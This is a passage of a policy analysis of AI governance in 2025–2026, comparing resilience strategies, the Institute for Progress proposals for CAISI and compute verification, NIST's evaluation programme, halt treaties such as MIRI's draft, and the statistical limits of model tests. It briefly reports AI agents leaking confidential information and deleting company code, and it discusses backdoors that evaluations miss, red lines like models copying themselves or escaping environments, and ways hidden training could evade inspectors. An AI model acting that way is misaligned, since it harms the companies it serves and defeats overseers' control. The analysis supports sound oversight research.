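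Attackers can also do serious damage with a model well behind the frontier. The committees describe attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Those banks could not have learned from a ranking of countries whether their defences were good enough.

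The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". In June 2025, Lutnick had given CAISI the job of looking for backdoors. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers capability, hijacking and safeguards, but none of the tests it describes is designed to find a backdoor.

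## Plans to measure AI without controlling its release, 2025 to 2026

The South Korean banks that an attacker hit in autumn 2026 needed stronger defences, whichever country's AI model the attacker used. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had argued for prioritising such defences the year before in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They want governments to learn much more about AI and protect the things people might use it to attack, but not to decide which models a company may release.

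### Where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the danger

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy about as slowly, so they think most of its benefits and harms will come when people put it to use rather than when a company trains a better model.

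A follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026 acknowledged that a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a factory to use AI, so it made a different argument about deliberate misuse, which is that a model usually can't detect what its work is for. Someone planning to steal passwords might ask it to collect facts from social media profiles and then write a persuasive email. Both tasks are ordinary, and a marketing department might want the same email, so a model strict enough to refuse the thief would also refuse the marketers. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the attack no matter who or what wrote the message.

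Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that test scores reveal much about real use. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge more than the skills of a working lawyer. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather see studies of professionals using AI in realistic conditions, research on how attackers actually use it, and compulsory reports of failures. UK AISI's virus study, which compared people with and without a model, comes fairly close to this, unlike a score on a set of hacking challenges.

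### The case against licences

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both licences to build or distribute powerful models and bans on open weights. They call both policies nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would have to search ever more widely for people who ignored the rules. If the rules worked and most software depended on a few approved models, one flaw could expose all of it, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. A country that had relied on keeping a model secret would also have few other defences if the weights leaked.

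They also object on political grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count estimates of AI catastrophe among those beliefs because there is no record of similar events and no precise model from which to calculate the risk. The scientists who want a release gate conclude from the same lack of evidence that developers should have to prove their models safe. More data might narrow this disagreement, but part of it is about who should bear the burden while the evidence is missing.

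They do not object to licences for particular uses of AI. They say the threat of losing a licence helped keep self-driving car companies careful, and that Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence. A regulator can watch cars on the road and suspend the company that runs them, but it cannot observe everything people do with a general-purpose model in the same way.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger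 its justification must be. A compulsory release licence created by emergency order would have all three.

They rate voluntary testing before release as fairly low on this scale, and think it could give defenders time to prepare if governments do it well. UK AISI's early tests would therefore fit their plan. They support their wider case with the history of encryption, which the US government once restricted for fear of helping criminals. It opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. But encryption mainly protects people, so it supports their case more easily than a system that helped someone design a virus would.

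### Resilience and the expertise it needs

Resilience is a system's capacity to deal with harm, and building it means acting before the harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor include measures as broad as protecting the free press. They also want transparency rules for developers, early warning systems, whistleblower protection and incentives for defenders to use AI. They hope people who disagree about superintelligence can support these measures, which would help whichever side is right. They also recommend riskier measures, such as encouraging open-weight models and having several regulators instead of one, and admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They say governments should be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

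"Technical expertise in government" is one item on this list, and the 2025 essay does not propose a testing institute. The 2026 essay would also have the government fund defences, build the early warning systems and get information quickly to the people who need it. AI-assisted testers would look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids. Trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the controls on materials and equipment. A testing institute could run that exercise, but its findings would go to suppliers rather than to anyone deciding whether to release a model.

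Some evidence suggests that defenders can keep up. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, yet they became standard tools for defenders. UK AISI's Zero Energy result is less encouraging, because two OpenAI models got past many recommended defences. Ordinary good practice may not be enough unless defenders also run similar models against their own networks and fix the flaws they find.

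### The Institute for Progress and its 23 recommendations

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately "pacing" automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. On 6 August the Institute for Progress, an American innovation think tank, published a response led by Tim Fist and Saif Khan. They found good evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but mixed evidence that this had sped up AI progress. Anthropic's measurements showed a faster trend, while independent measurements by Epoch AI did not.

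Fist and Khan therefore looked for preparations that a government would be unlikely to regret. Each measure had to meet five conditions:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little or brings clear benefits even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
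- It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

They thought 23 measures met these conditions. Many would suit Narayanan and Kapoor, including transparency rules and money for cyber and biological defences. But seven are meant to extend the American lead over China, partly through tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor listed such controls as a form of nonproliferation. A year later they called chip controls a "modest" intervention, but said the controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

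The Institute for Progress wants a testing institute and proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, but it considers the centre's autonomy more important than its size. CAISI would be the government's main source of AI expertise, with direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official. It would organise outside testers, pay companies for priority safety and security work, and advise on export controls. Health, cybersecurity and finance agencies would use its evaluations in their own fields.

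CAISI would also place staff inside the companies to keep the government informed about their main research projects and the models they used internally. This is far more access than Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. It would keep the government from learning about a model too late, but it could make the testers less independent, since officials who work beside a company's staff and pay for some of its research may be reluctant to publish a damaging report.

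### Do the risk thresholds amount to a gate?

CAISI would consult companies and outside testers and write guidelines for a sudden acceleration in AI progress. These would include thresholds for unacceptable risk. Fist and Khan give several examples, purely as illustrations:

- AI capabilities improve faster than a set rate.
- An AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.
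- Someone uses an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon with commercially available equipment below a set cost.
- Misaligned AI systems cause more than a set amount of harm.

Crossing a threshold "would trigger consideration" of moving researchers and computing power from automated AI research to safety research, society's defences, or products that spread existing AI. The guidelines would have to explain how to do this while keeping the companies commercially viable. Fist and Khan do not say what would persuade a company to take its best researchers off its most valuable project.

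This alone would not stop anyone from releasing a model. But the guidelines would also contain "if-then" commitments, in which a certain level of capability or risk triggers a safety measure or a decision about release. That is very close to a release gate. The proposal says that it does not ask governments or companies to commit to any particular guidelines, and that the main benefit is having planned ahead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the proposal, Fist, Khan and colleagues add that they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. Clark (2026) similarly describes the recommendations as giving governments more options in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*.

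Nobody would have the power to enforce the thresholds, so they would not control the release of models. But they would make such control much easier to introduce. A government with agreed thresholds, officials inside the companies and a written plan for redirecting the companies' computers would need little more than a law. That law could cover more than the scientists' plan for controlling release, because it would also apply to research on models that a company never releases.

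The law might also be easier to defend by Kapoor and Narayanan's standards than a release licence. A licence restricts a company because a stranger might misuse its product, whereas a company running dangerous automated research would itself be responsible for the danger. Congress could pass the law in the normal way. The law would still be based largely on expected harm, so Kapoor and Narayanan's demand that advocates specify in advance where the restrictions would stop still applies.

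### A consortium to check how computers are used

Companies and countries that agreed to limit automated research would be tempted to cheat. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium, which would develop ways to check what a data centre's computers are doing without exposing the owner's secrets. This work requires different skills from testing models, although a future treaty might need both kinds of work.

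Power meters could help distinguish training a model from running one, because training usually draws more electricity, with large coordinated peaks. An owner might disguise this pattern, at some cost. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the computations and compare the results. Chips could report how they are used, or a trusted AI system could examine confidential records, report only whether someone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. None of these methods is mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

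The consortium would supply hardware for experiments and offer prizes. In the most ambitious competition, each team would get a small cluster of AI chips and agree to mock rules, for example that it may run models but not train them. A team could then win money by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated. The consortium would also coordinate building a data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify. Fist and Khan think government leadership may be needed to get rival companies to cooperate, but concede that American involvement could make other governments trust the technology less.

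### Measurement as NIST and its partners practise it

In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, an organisation submits its own data and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the same data under the same scoring rules. The data stay private, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules, and the programme has no risk thresholds.

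The first three tasks involve quantum dots, genomics and events in video, according to NIST's *FAQs*. Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons and may be useful in quantum computers. All three tasks require models to analyse images, and none is a test of hacking or weapons. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists their fields as quantum science, genomics and public safety.

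The owner of the data finds out which models do the job well, and developers find out how their models compare with others. NIST will publish the scores, with their uncertainty, on a leaderboard. The leaderboard started with results from only one model, but NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. NIST does not endorse any product and warns that a model's scores may not carry over to new data or tasks.

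Keeping the test data private would not have exposed Epic's mistake. If NIST had tested the sepsis tool on unseen hospital records that also showed who had received antibiotics, the tool would probably have scored well again. Finding the mistake required trying the tool on patients whom no doctor had yet diagnosed. A hospital can therefore use NIST's programme to choose which models to trial, but it still has to run the trial.

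The international network of testing institutes has also moved towards measurement. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Britain became coordinator of the network, whose other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on making the science of measurement keep pace with AI, and argues that public trust is vital to adoption. Members had been exchanging testing methods from the start, so their daily work may have changed less than the new name suggests.

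UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out several basic practices that members had agreed on by February 2026. Testers should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and include estimates of uncertainty. They should also test in several languages, because safeguards may work differently in each. Members did not settle whether a test needs a risk model, an explicit theory of how the ability being measured could cause harm. A security tester can hardly do without one, but a tester who is only comparing models on public benchmarks may not need one.

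In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises papers by individual members. Canada's institute favoured publishing as much as possible about methods, except details that would help attackers or spoil the test. France's institute advised testers with limited resources to ask first who would use a result and what finding would change that person's next step. This is good advice, and a reason not to measure AI without a decision in mind, a danger Whittlestone and Clark had also seen.

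The network can't enforce its guidance, and China is not a member. The Institute for Progress would like the network to work with similar institutes elsewhere, including China's, on risk guidelines and verification.

### Resilience as an advantage over rivals

People who mainly want their country to win the AI race may care little about measurement or resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Jackson (2026) tries to persuade them that both matter. He borrows a description of the competition as five races: to develop human-level AI, use it throughout the economy, dominate the world market, gain military power, and avoid a race to the bottom on safety. He argues that the overall winner is the country that accumulates the most net benefit, meaning the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

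A country that develops advanced AI second could therefore end up ahead. In an invented example, one country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents and misuse. Another starts two years later, gains the same amount each year and loses only 20. Eight years after the first country started, each has a net gain of 480, and the second country leads from then on.

Jackson expects accidents because companies are adding unpredictable AI agents to systems that are already complicated and closely connected. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued long ago that some accidents in such systems are inevitable, whatever their safety devices. Agents have already leaked confidential information and deleted companies' code. In a Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

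Jackson's argument applies to futures between radical abundance and catastrophe. It would fail if the leading country could use its head start to shut out everyone else, as Aschenbrenner supposes in his plan for a race to superintelligence. Jackson also thinks a lasting strategy depends less on how companies develop models than on how people deploy them, and he wants firms, local governments and individuals to help. A frontier testing institute is therefore less central to his case than to the similar case made by Egan and colleagues.

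### Whether measurement comes too late

A government that can only measure AI may discover a danger too late to prevent it. UK AISI's Zero Energy findings, for example, came out only after OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Fist and Khan themselves warn that automated research could speed up AI progress quickly and with little notice. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators could act too late if people adopted AI very rapidly for important tasks. As of 2025 they had seen no example of this, and they wanted governments to track the speed of adoption.

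Kapoor and Narayanan's main reply is that a release gate would not gain much time either. They say widely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They would use that time to strengthen defences, which also work against foreign models, stolen models and attackers who use no AI.

Events in 2026 gave both sides evidence. In early August the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese organisations would have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left the United States about four months to prepare. About three weeks later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits. Few hospitals or power companies can repair their systems in three weeks, so the warning came too late to help much. But an American release gate would not have applied to Z.ai. For hacking, then, the reply is stronger against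 a gate in one country than against an agreement that included China.

Biological weapons are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect existing defences against bioterrorism, such as controls on dangerous materials, to also work against attackers who use AI. The Institute for Progress is more worried, because AI can supply an attacker with missing knowledge much faster than anyone can build vaccine factories or install air filters. It wants CAISI to evaluate new models for biological risks. It also wants compulsory screening of DNA orders, which Narayanan and Kapoor support too.

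Resilience also requires a government that can pass laws, spend money and coordinate its agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States has done this badly, and call its resilience policies so far "underwhelming". They oppose extraordinary restrictions but expect policymakers to be forced into them if this doesn't improve.

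## Halt proposals and the place of model tests in a treaty, 2023 to 2026

Halt advocates also think that the rules have to be international, because rules in one country achieve little while other countries keep building AI. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the most detailed of several halt plans published since 2023. The plans all restrict AI development, but they differ on how much should depend on test results.

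### What the plans ask of testers

The simplest kind of halt is a worldwide cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) combined a cap with a duty to show, through safety evaluations, that risks stay below an acceptable level. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft treaty from November 2023, made the cap its main provision. Inspectors can enforce a cap without testing any models, because they only have to count the operations used in training.

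The campaign group PauseAI wants a new international agency to approve large training runs and to test models before approving their deployment. PauseAI (2024) would forbid training anything more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety can be guaranteed. The rule covers models that have more than a trillion parameters, take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or are expected to be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI (2025) replaced the last criterion with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. The agency has to decide before training starts, so it must rely on a forecast of the score, which a test could check only afterwards. Both versions warn that "fully relying on model evaluations is not enough".

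PauseAI still considers tests important for determining when governments should order a halt. The red lines in its *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* include a model that can copy itself and one that can build more powerful models. Either could cause harm inside a company before release, so PauseAI wants governments to halt development as well as deployment. It sees governments' existing testing as an opportunity, because using the same tests and agreeing on some red lines would be a step towards a treaty.

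The campaign group ControlAI would give the existing testing institutes much more power. Its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) starts with national laws and institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then adds international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing the national measures. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the institutes into independent regulators. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and regulators could withdraw licences and delete AI systems. Regulators would also enforce bans on certain abilities, such as escaping from a designated environment, even in models below the computing threshold, which would be hard to do without capability tests. Making Britain's institute a regulator would reverse a decision made at its founding.

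The Existential Risk Observatory, another non-profit, proposes that countries pause AI development when testing institutes judge that its risks, including loss of control, have become unacceptable. Its *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* builds on the "if-then commitments" that Bengio and colleagues recommended, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) develops the idea further. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* applies a similar trigger to companies, which would pause together when a model failed its tests.

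*Keep the Future Human* (2025), a plan by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, relies more on hardware. It proposes global limits on the computing power used to train models and to run them. Chips could be licensed for a small amount of work at a time, so an authority could switch a model off by declining to renew the licence.

A treaty that halts AI development now differs mainly in timing from one that halts it after a bad test result. Waiting is reasonable only if testers see warning signs well before a model becomes dangerous and governments can still stop development in the time that remains. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by MIRI researchers, identifies the first condition as a premise of many safety cases. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares continued development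 to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is. Scher would therefore halt development now.

### The two bodies in MIRI's draft

MIRI published its fifteen-article draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two countries, would set policy and the budget and approve inspections of suspicious sites. It could act only if its members agreed.

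The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work through divisions that track chips, check how data centres use them, control research and review AI models. The Executive Council appoints its Director-General for four years, and each council member can veto its decisions. In an emergency the Director-General can change the training limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

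A worrying test result could therefore lead to a lower limit within a day, but either government could stop the limit from becoming permanent. Scher and colleagues point out that requiring consensus protects the agreement from pressure to relax its rules. The same requirement makes the rules hard to tighten, which would usually be the appropriate response to a worrying test result.

### Training limits and the power to pause

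The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Article II sets the limits and Article IV applies them.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report, approval and possible monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

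These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published weights, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times what the draft allows. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit. Under the draft, people could keep using these models but could not improve them with large amounts of extra training. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

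Before a run in the monitored range, the developer's government must give the technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must each approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can pause that run, or every run of the same type, until it considers them safe to continue. Article IV doesn't define "worrisome", so the testers would need their own criteria. A government could also veto a pause.

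### Why chips matter more than tests

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do but, like Anderljung and colleagues, settle for limiting computing power. A developer knows before training starts how much computing power it will use, and inspectors can find and count the chips that supply it. The most advanced chips come from very few factories, perhaps three by Scher's speculative estimate.

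Most of the verification in the draft therefore consists of monitoring chips. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would then use cameras, power measurements and reruns of sample computations to check what the chips were doing. The Institute for Progress wants its verification consortium to develop methods of this kind.

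A state that trains a model in secret will not submit it for testing, so its rivals have to find the chips, intercept communications or hear from a whistleblower. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 100,000 H100s easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Inspectors may also struggle to confirm that researchers have stopped working on banned topics, which include more efficient ways to train general-purpose models.

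If a state breaks the agreement, others can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its AI facilities. A test result alone would be weak grounds for that, because a surprisingly high score might come from better data rather than a violation. Inspectors would have to examine the training records and the chips to determine the cause.

### How tests correct the limits

Article XIII uses model tests more narrowly. The technical body may test models from declared training runs, and the results "will inform" whether it needs to revise the limits on training, the rules on chips and the boundaries of banned research. Scher says the aim is "situational awareness", meaning that the body should know whether AI is still improving and why.

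The limits need correcting because developers learn to get more from the same computing power. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. To keep the most capable permitted model at today's level, the technical body would have to divide the limit by nine:

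10²⁴ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ operations.

The rule on chips would have to change too. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster is an impractical way to break the original limit. But they could perform 1.1 × 10²³ operations in about 81 days. To preserve the two-year delay, the technical body would have to require monitoring of clusters with as few as two chips. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, would match a run of 10²⁴ today.

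Scher and colleagues want to ban research into more efficient training mainly for this reason. The limits could stay where they are if the ban worked perfectly, but it probably won't. Nobody can know in advance how much progress will continue, so the technical body has to measure the rate.

To do so, it could give the same secret tasks to models trained in different years. Suppose that when the agreement starts, models trained with 10²³, 3 × 10²³ and 9 × 10²³ operations solve 20%, 30% and 40% of the tasks. Two years later, a new model trained with 10²³ operations solves 40%, matching an old model that needed nine times as much computing power. Efficiency has therefore tripled each year, and the limit should fall from 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²³. If the new model solves only 30%, efficiency has tripled over the two years, and a limit of about 3.3 × 10²³ would be low enough.

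The difference between those two limits depends on ten percentage points, so the test needs many tasks. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size between two models on 100 tasks, but on 400 tasks the gap would be about three standard errors, which is much harder to explain by chance.

Testers would also have to run the old models again because, as Scher and colleagues note, better elicitation could raise those models' scores too. If the old models improve as much as the new one, training has not become more efficient and a lower training limit would not help. The technical body would then have to consider restricting how people use existing models.

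This method can also miss secret progress. Declared runs are allowed to use only approved techniques, so a laboratory that secretly found a much better one would have a strong reason to leave it out of the models it submits. The tests would measure how fast declared training was improving, but secret training might be improving much faster. The technical body should therefore treat the measured rate as a minimum and set the limit lower than the calculation suggests.

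### Who sees the results

Under Article XIII, the technical body's officials do the testing, at its facilities or in monitored data centres. They may tell member governments which tests they ran and summarise the results. Governments get access to models they did not train only if the owner agrees. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the details as "secret by default". The Director-General can release them to governments or the public if that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

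Article X gives the two leading countries much more access. The technical body must pass all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that they can check compliance independently. Read literally, this covers full test results and perhaps even the model checkpoints that developers hand over, which would contradict the protection in Article XIII. Negotiators would have to resolve this before either country submitted a valuable model. Other members would depend on whatever the technical body chose to tell them, and ordinary citizens would usually learn nothing, so the tests would do little to reassure the public.

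Appendix B lists steps that governments could take before any treaty. One is a "cross-functional team" within the US government to assess existing and planned AI models, both American and foreign. It would use a standard framework, identify important milestones in AI development and prepare responses before models reach them. Appendix B describes a function rather than a new institute and does not name CAISI, which was already doing much of this work by November 2025. The main additions would be assessing models that companies have only planned and deciding in advance what to do about them.

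The halt plan and the national-security plans thus call for nearly the same US government team. Egan and colleagues want its findings to help the United States stay ahead. Scher and colleagues want the government to understand the danger well enough to negotiate a halt, and they admit that their agreement would give up the American lead.

### Would the tests come in time?

Testers can examine a model only once it is at least partly trained, and by then it may already be dangerous. Scher and colleagues say this is why the draft first limits computing power, to below the level at which they expect danger. Testing checkpoints during a training run can also give earlier warning than testing the finished model.

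The gap between the limit and the danger level gives testers some time. According to MIRI, about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, and in August of that year Scher knew of no dangerous ones. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take about two years before a run at the 10²⁴ limit could match a 10²⁵ model from 2025, which is enough time for several rounds of tests. But a single discovery could remove most of that time at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate.

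The draft has also become dated since 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that once a model can cause catastrophic harm or do much of AI research, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them. That is harder to verify, because inspectors have to find out what a model is working on instead of just recognising a large training run. Companies have since automated more of their research, and Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.3, a capable hacking model. Neither fact proves that the models of 2026 could cause a catastrophe, but a treaty signed now could rely less on training limits than the draft does.

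### Would a state show its models to a rival?

Governments will not readily let a rival examine their best AI. A test could reveal military uses, and access to the weights would let the rival copy the model. The draft therefore gives the testing to the technical body and keeps models away from other governments. Inspectors cannot take data or storage devices out of a training facility. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, can have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners.

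The limits also make testing easier to accept. A new model would be trained with less computing power than DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download, so a government would usually risk little by submitting it. The inspections before training are more intrusive, because the developer must show its code and data to people from both countries.

Governments most want to protect the powerful models that already exist. Article XIII covers models from declared training runs, so it would not require tests of an older frontier model unless the owner trained it further under the agreement. This makes the draft easier to sign but leaves the technical body knowing least about the most capable models. It could test old models whose weights are public, but would need the owner's consent to test the others.

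### How far the US and China have got

Scher and colleagues do not expect countries to adopt the whole agreement at once, and Appendix C sketches how they might build up to it. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In the second, the two countries set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information each year about their most important AI systems, and warn each other of major training runs. They do not negotiate binding limits or try out methods of checking them until the third stage.

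After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported, however, that no written statement from the talks included this.

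The incident channel resembles one item from the second stage, and the remarks about human control are an informal version of part of the first stage. Trump's "guardrails" are too vague to verify. Without agreed limits on training, model tests have nothing to correct.

*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, objects that geopolitics is "quietly dismantling" even a limited slowdown that a few countries could verify. When Scher and colleagues republished the draft in conference proceedings in July 2026, they acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist. MIRI replies that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or near miss could change leaders' minds quickly. That is a reason to have a treaty ready, but it does not indicate when anyone might sign it.

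The two governments could start with a much smaller item from Appendix B, agreeing on standards for testing whether open-weight models help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Both sides could run the same tests on the same published weights and compare results without showing each other any secret models.

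## How much a decision can rest on a test result

American and Chinese testers who ran the same tests on the same published weights could still disagree about what the scores proved, especially if the model failed. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools, too few attempts or too little time. Test results are therefore stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

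### How scores mislead

Chance affects results most when a test is small. Testers usually calculate error bars using the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against this for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because the error bars are usually far too narrow. In the extreme case, if a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the usual formula gives a success rate of 0% with no margin of error. But a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of failing all ten.

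Large tests are noisy too. If two models each answer about 80% of 2,000 questions correctly, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat less if testers compare them question by question. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, reanalyses a public ranking of several models. A third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so a government shouldn't conclude much from a rival's model moving up one place.

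Even a precise score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do, because better elicitation may raise it. UK AISI raised one model's score by nearly ten percentage points after two weeks of work on its prompts and tools. A test with few attempts can also miss attacks that would succeed with more. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. Testers who run it ten times have an 82% chance of seeing no successes, but an attacker who runs it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on UK AISI's Zero Energy network, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000.

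Short access periods leave little time to find a model's best performance. UK AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted at most 96 hours, barely enough for two runs as long as the older GPT-6 Astra typically needed for Zero Energy. A tester who found a setup mistake after the first run would have time for only one more. Running many attempts in parallel produces a larger sample but gives testers no more time to learn from the first results.

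Developers can save testers some time by answering questions, but this only works if they answer honestly. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR, a non-profit evaluator, more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025).

Unlike poor elicitation, contamination can make a score too high, because the model has seen the test questions in training. Suppose a model can solve half the problems of some kind but has memorised the answers to 30 of a test's 100 questions. It gets those 30 right and half of the other 70, so it scores 65% instead of 50%. Testers who don't know which questions leaked can't correct for this. Leaked questions may partly explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on CAISI's private tests than on public ones.

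Secret questions don't stay hard for long, either. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR measures the longest software tasks that models can complete by how long a human programmer would need to do them. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks of about 30 seconds. That rose to three hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's longest hacking tasks, but six tasks are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of such tasks, a model with a true success rate of 61% would have about a 5% chance of solving all six.

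Harder tests only partly solve this, because older models may score zero on them and leave nothing to compare. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its analysis of the pace of progress was limited mainly by a shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide range of models. Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

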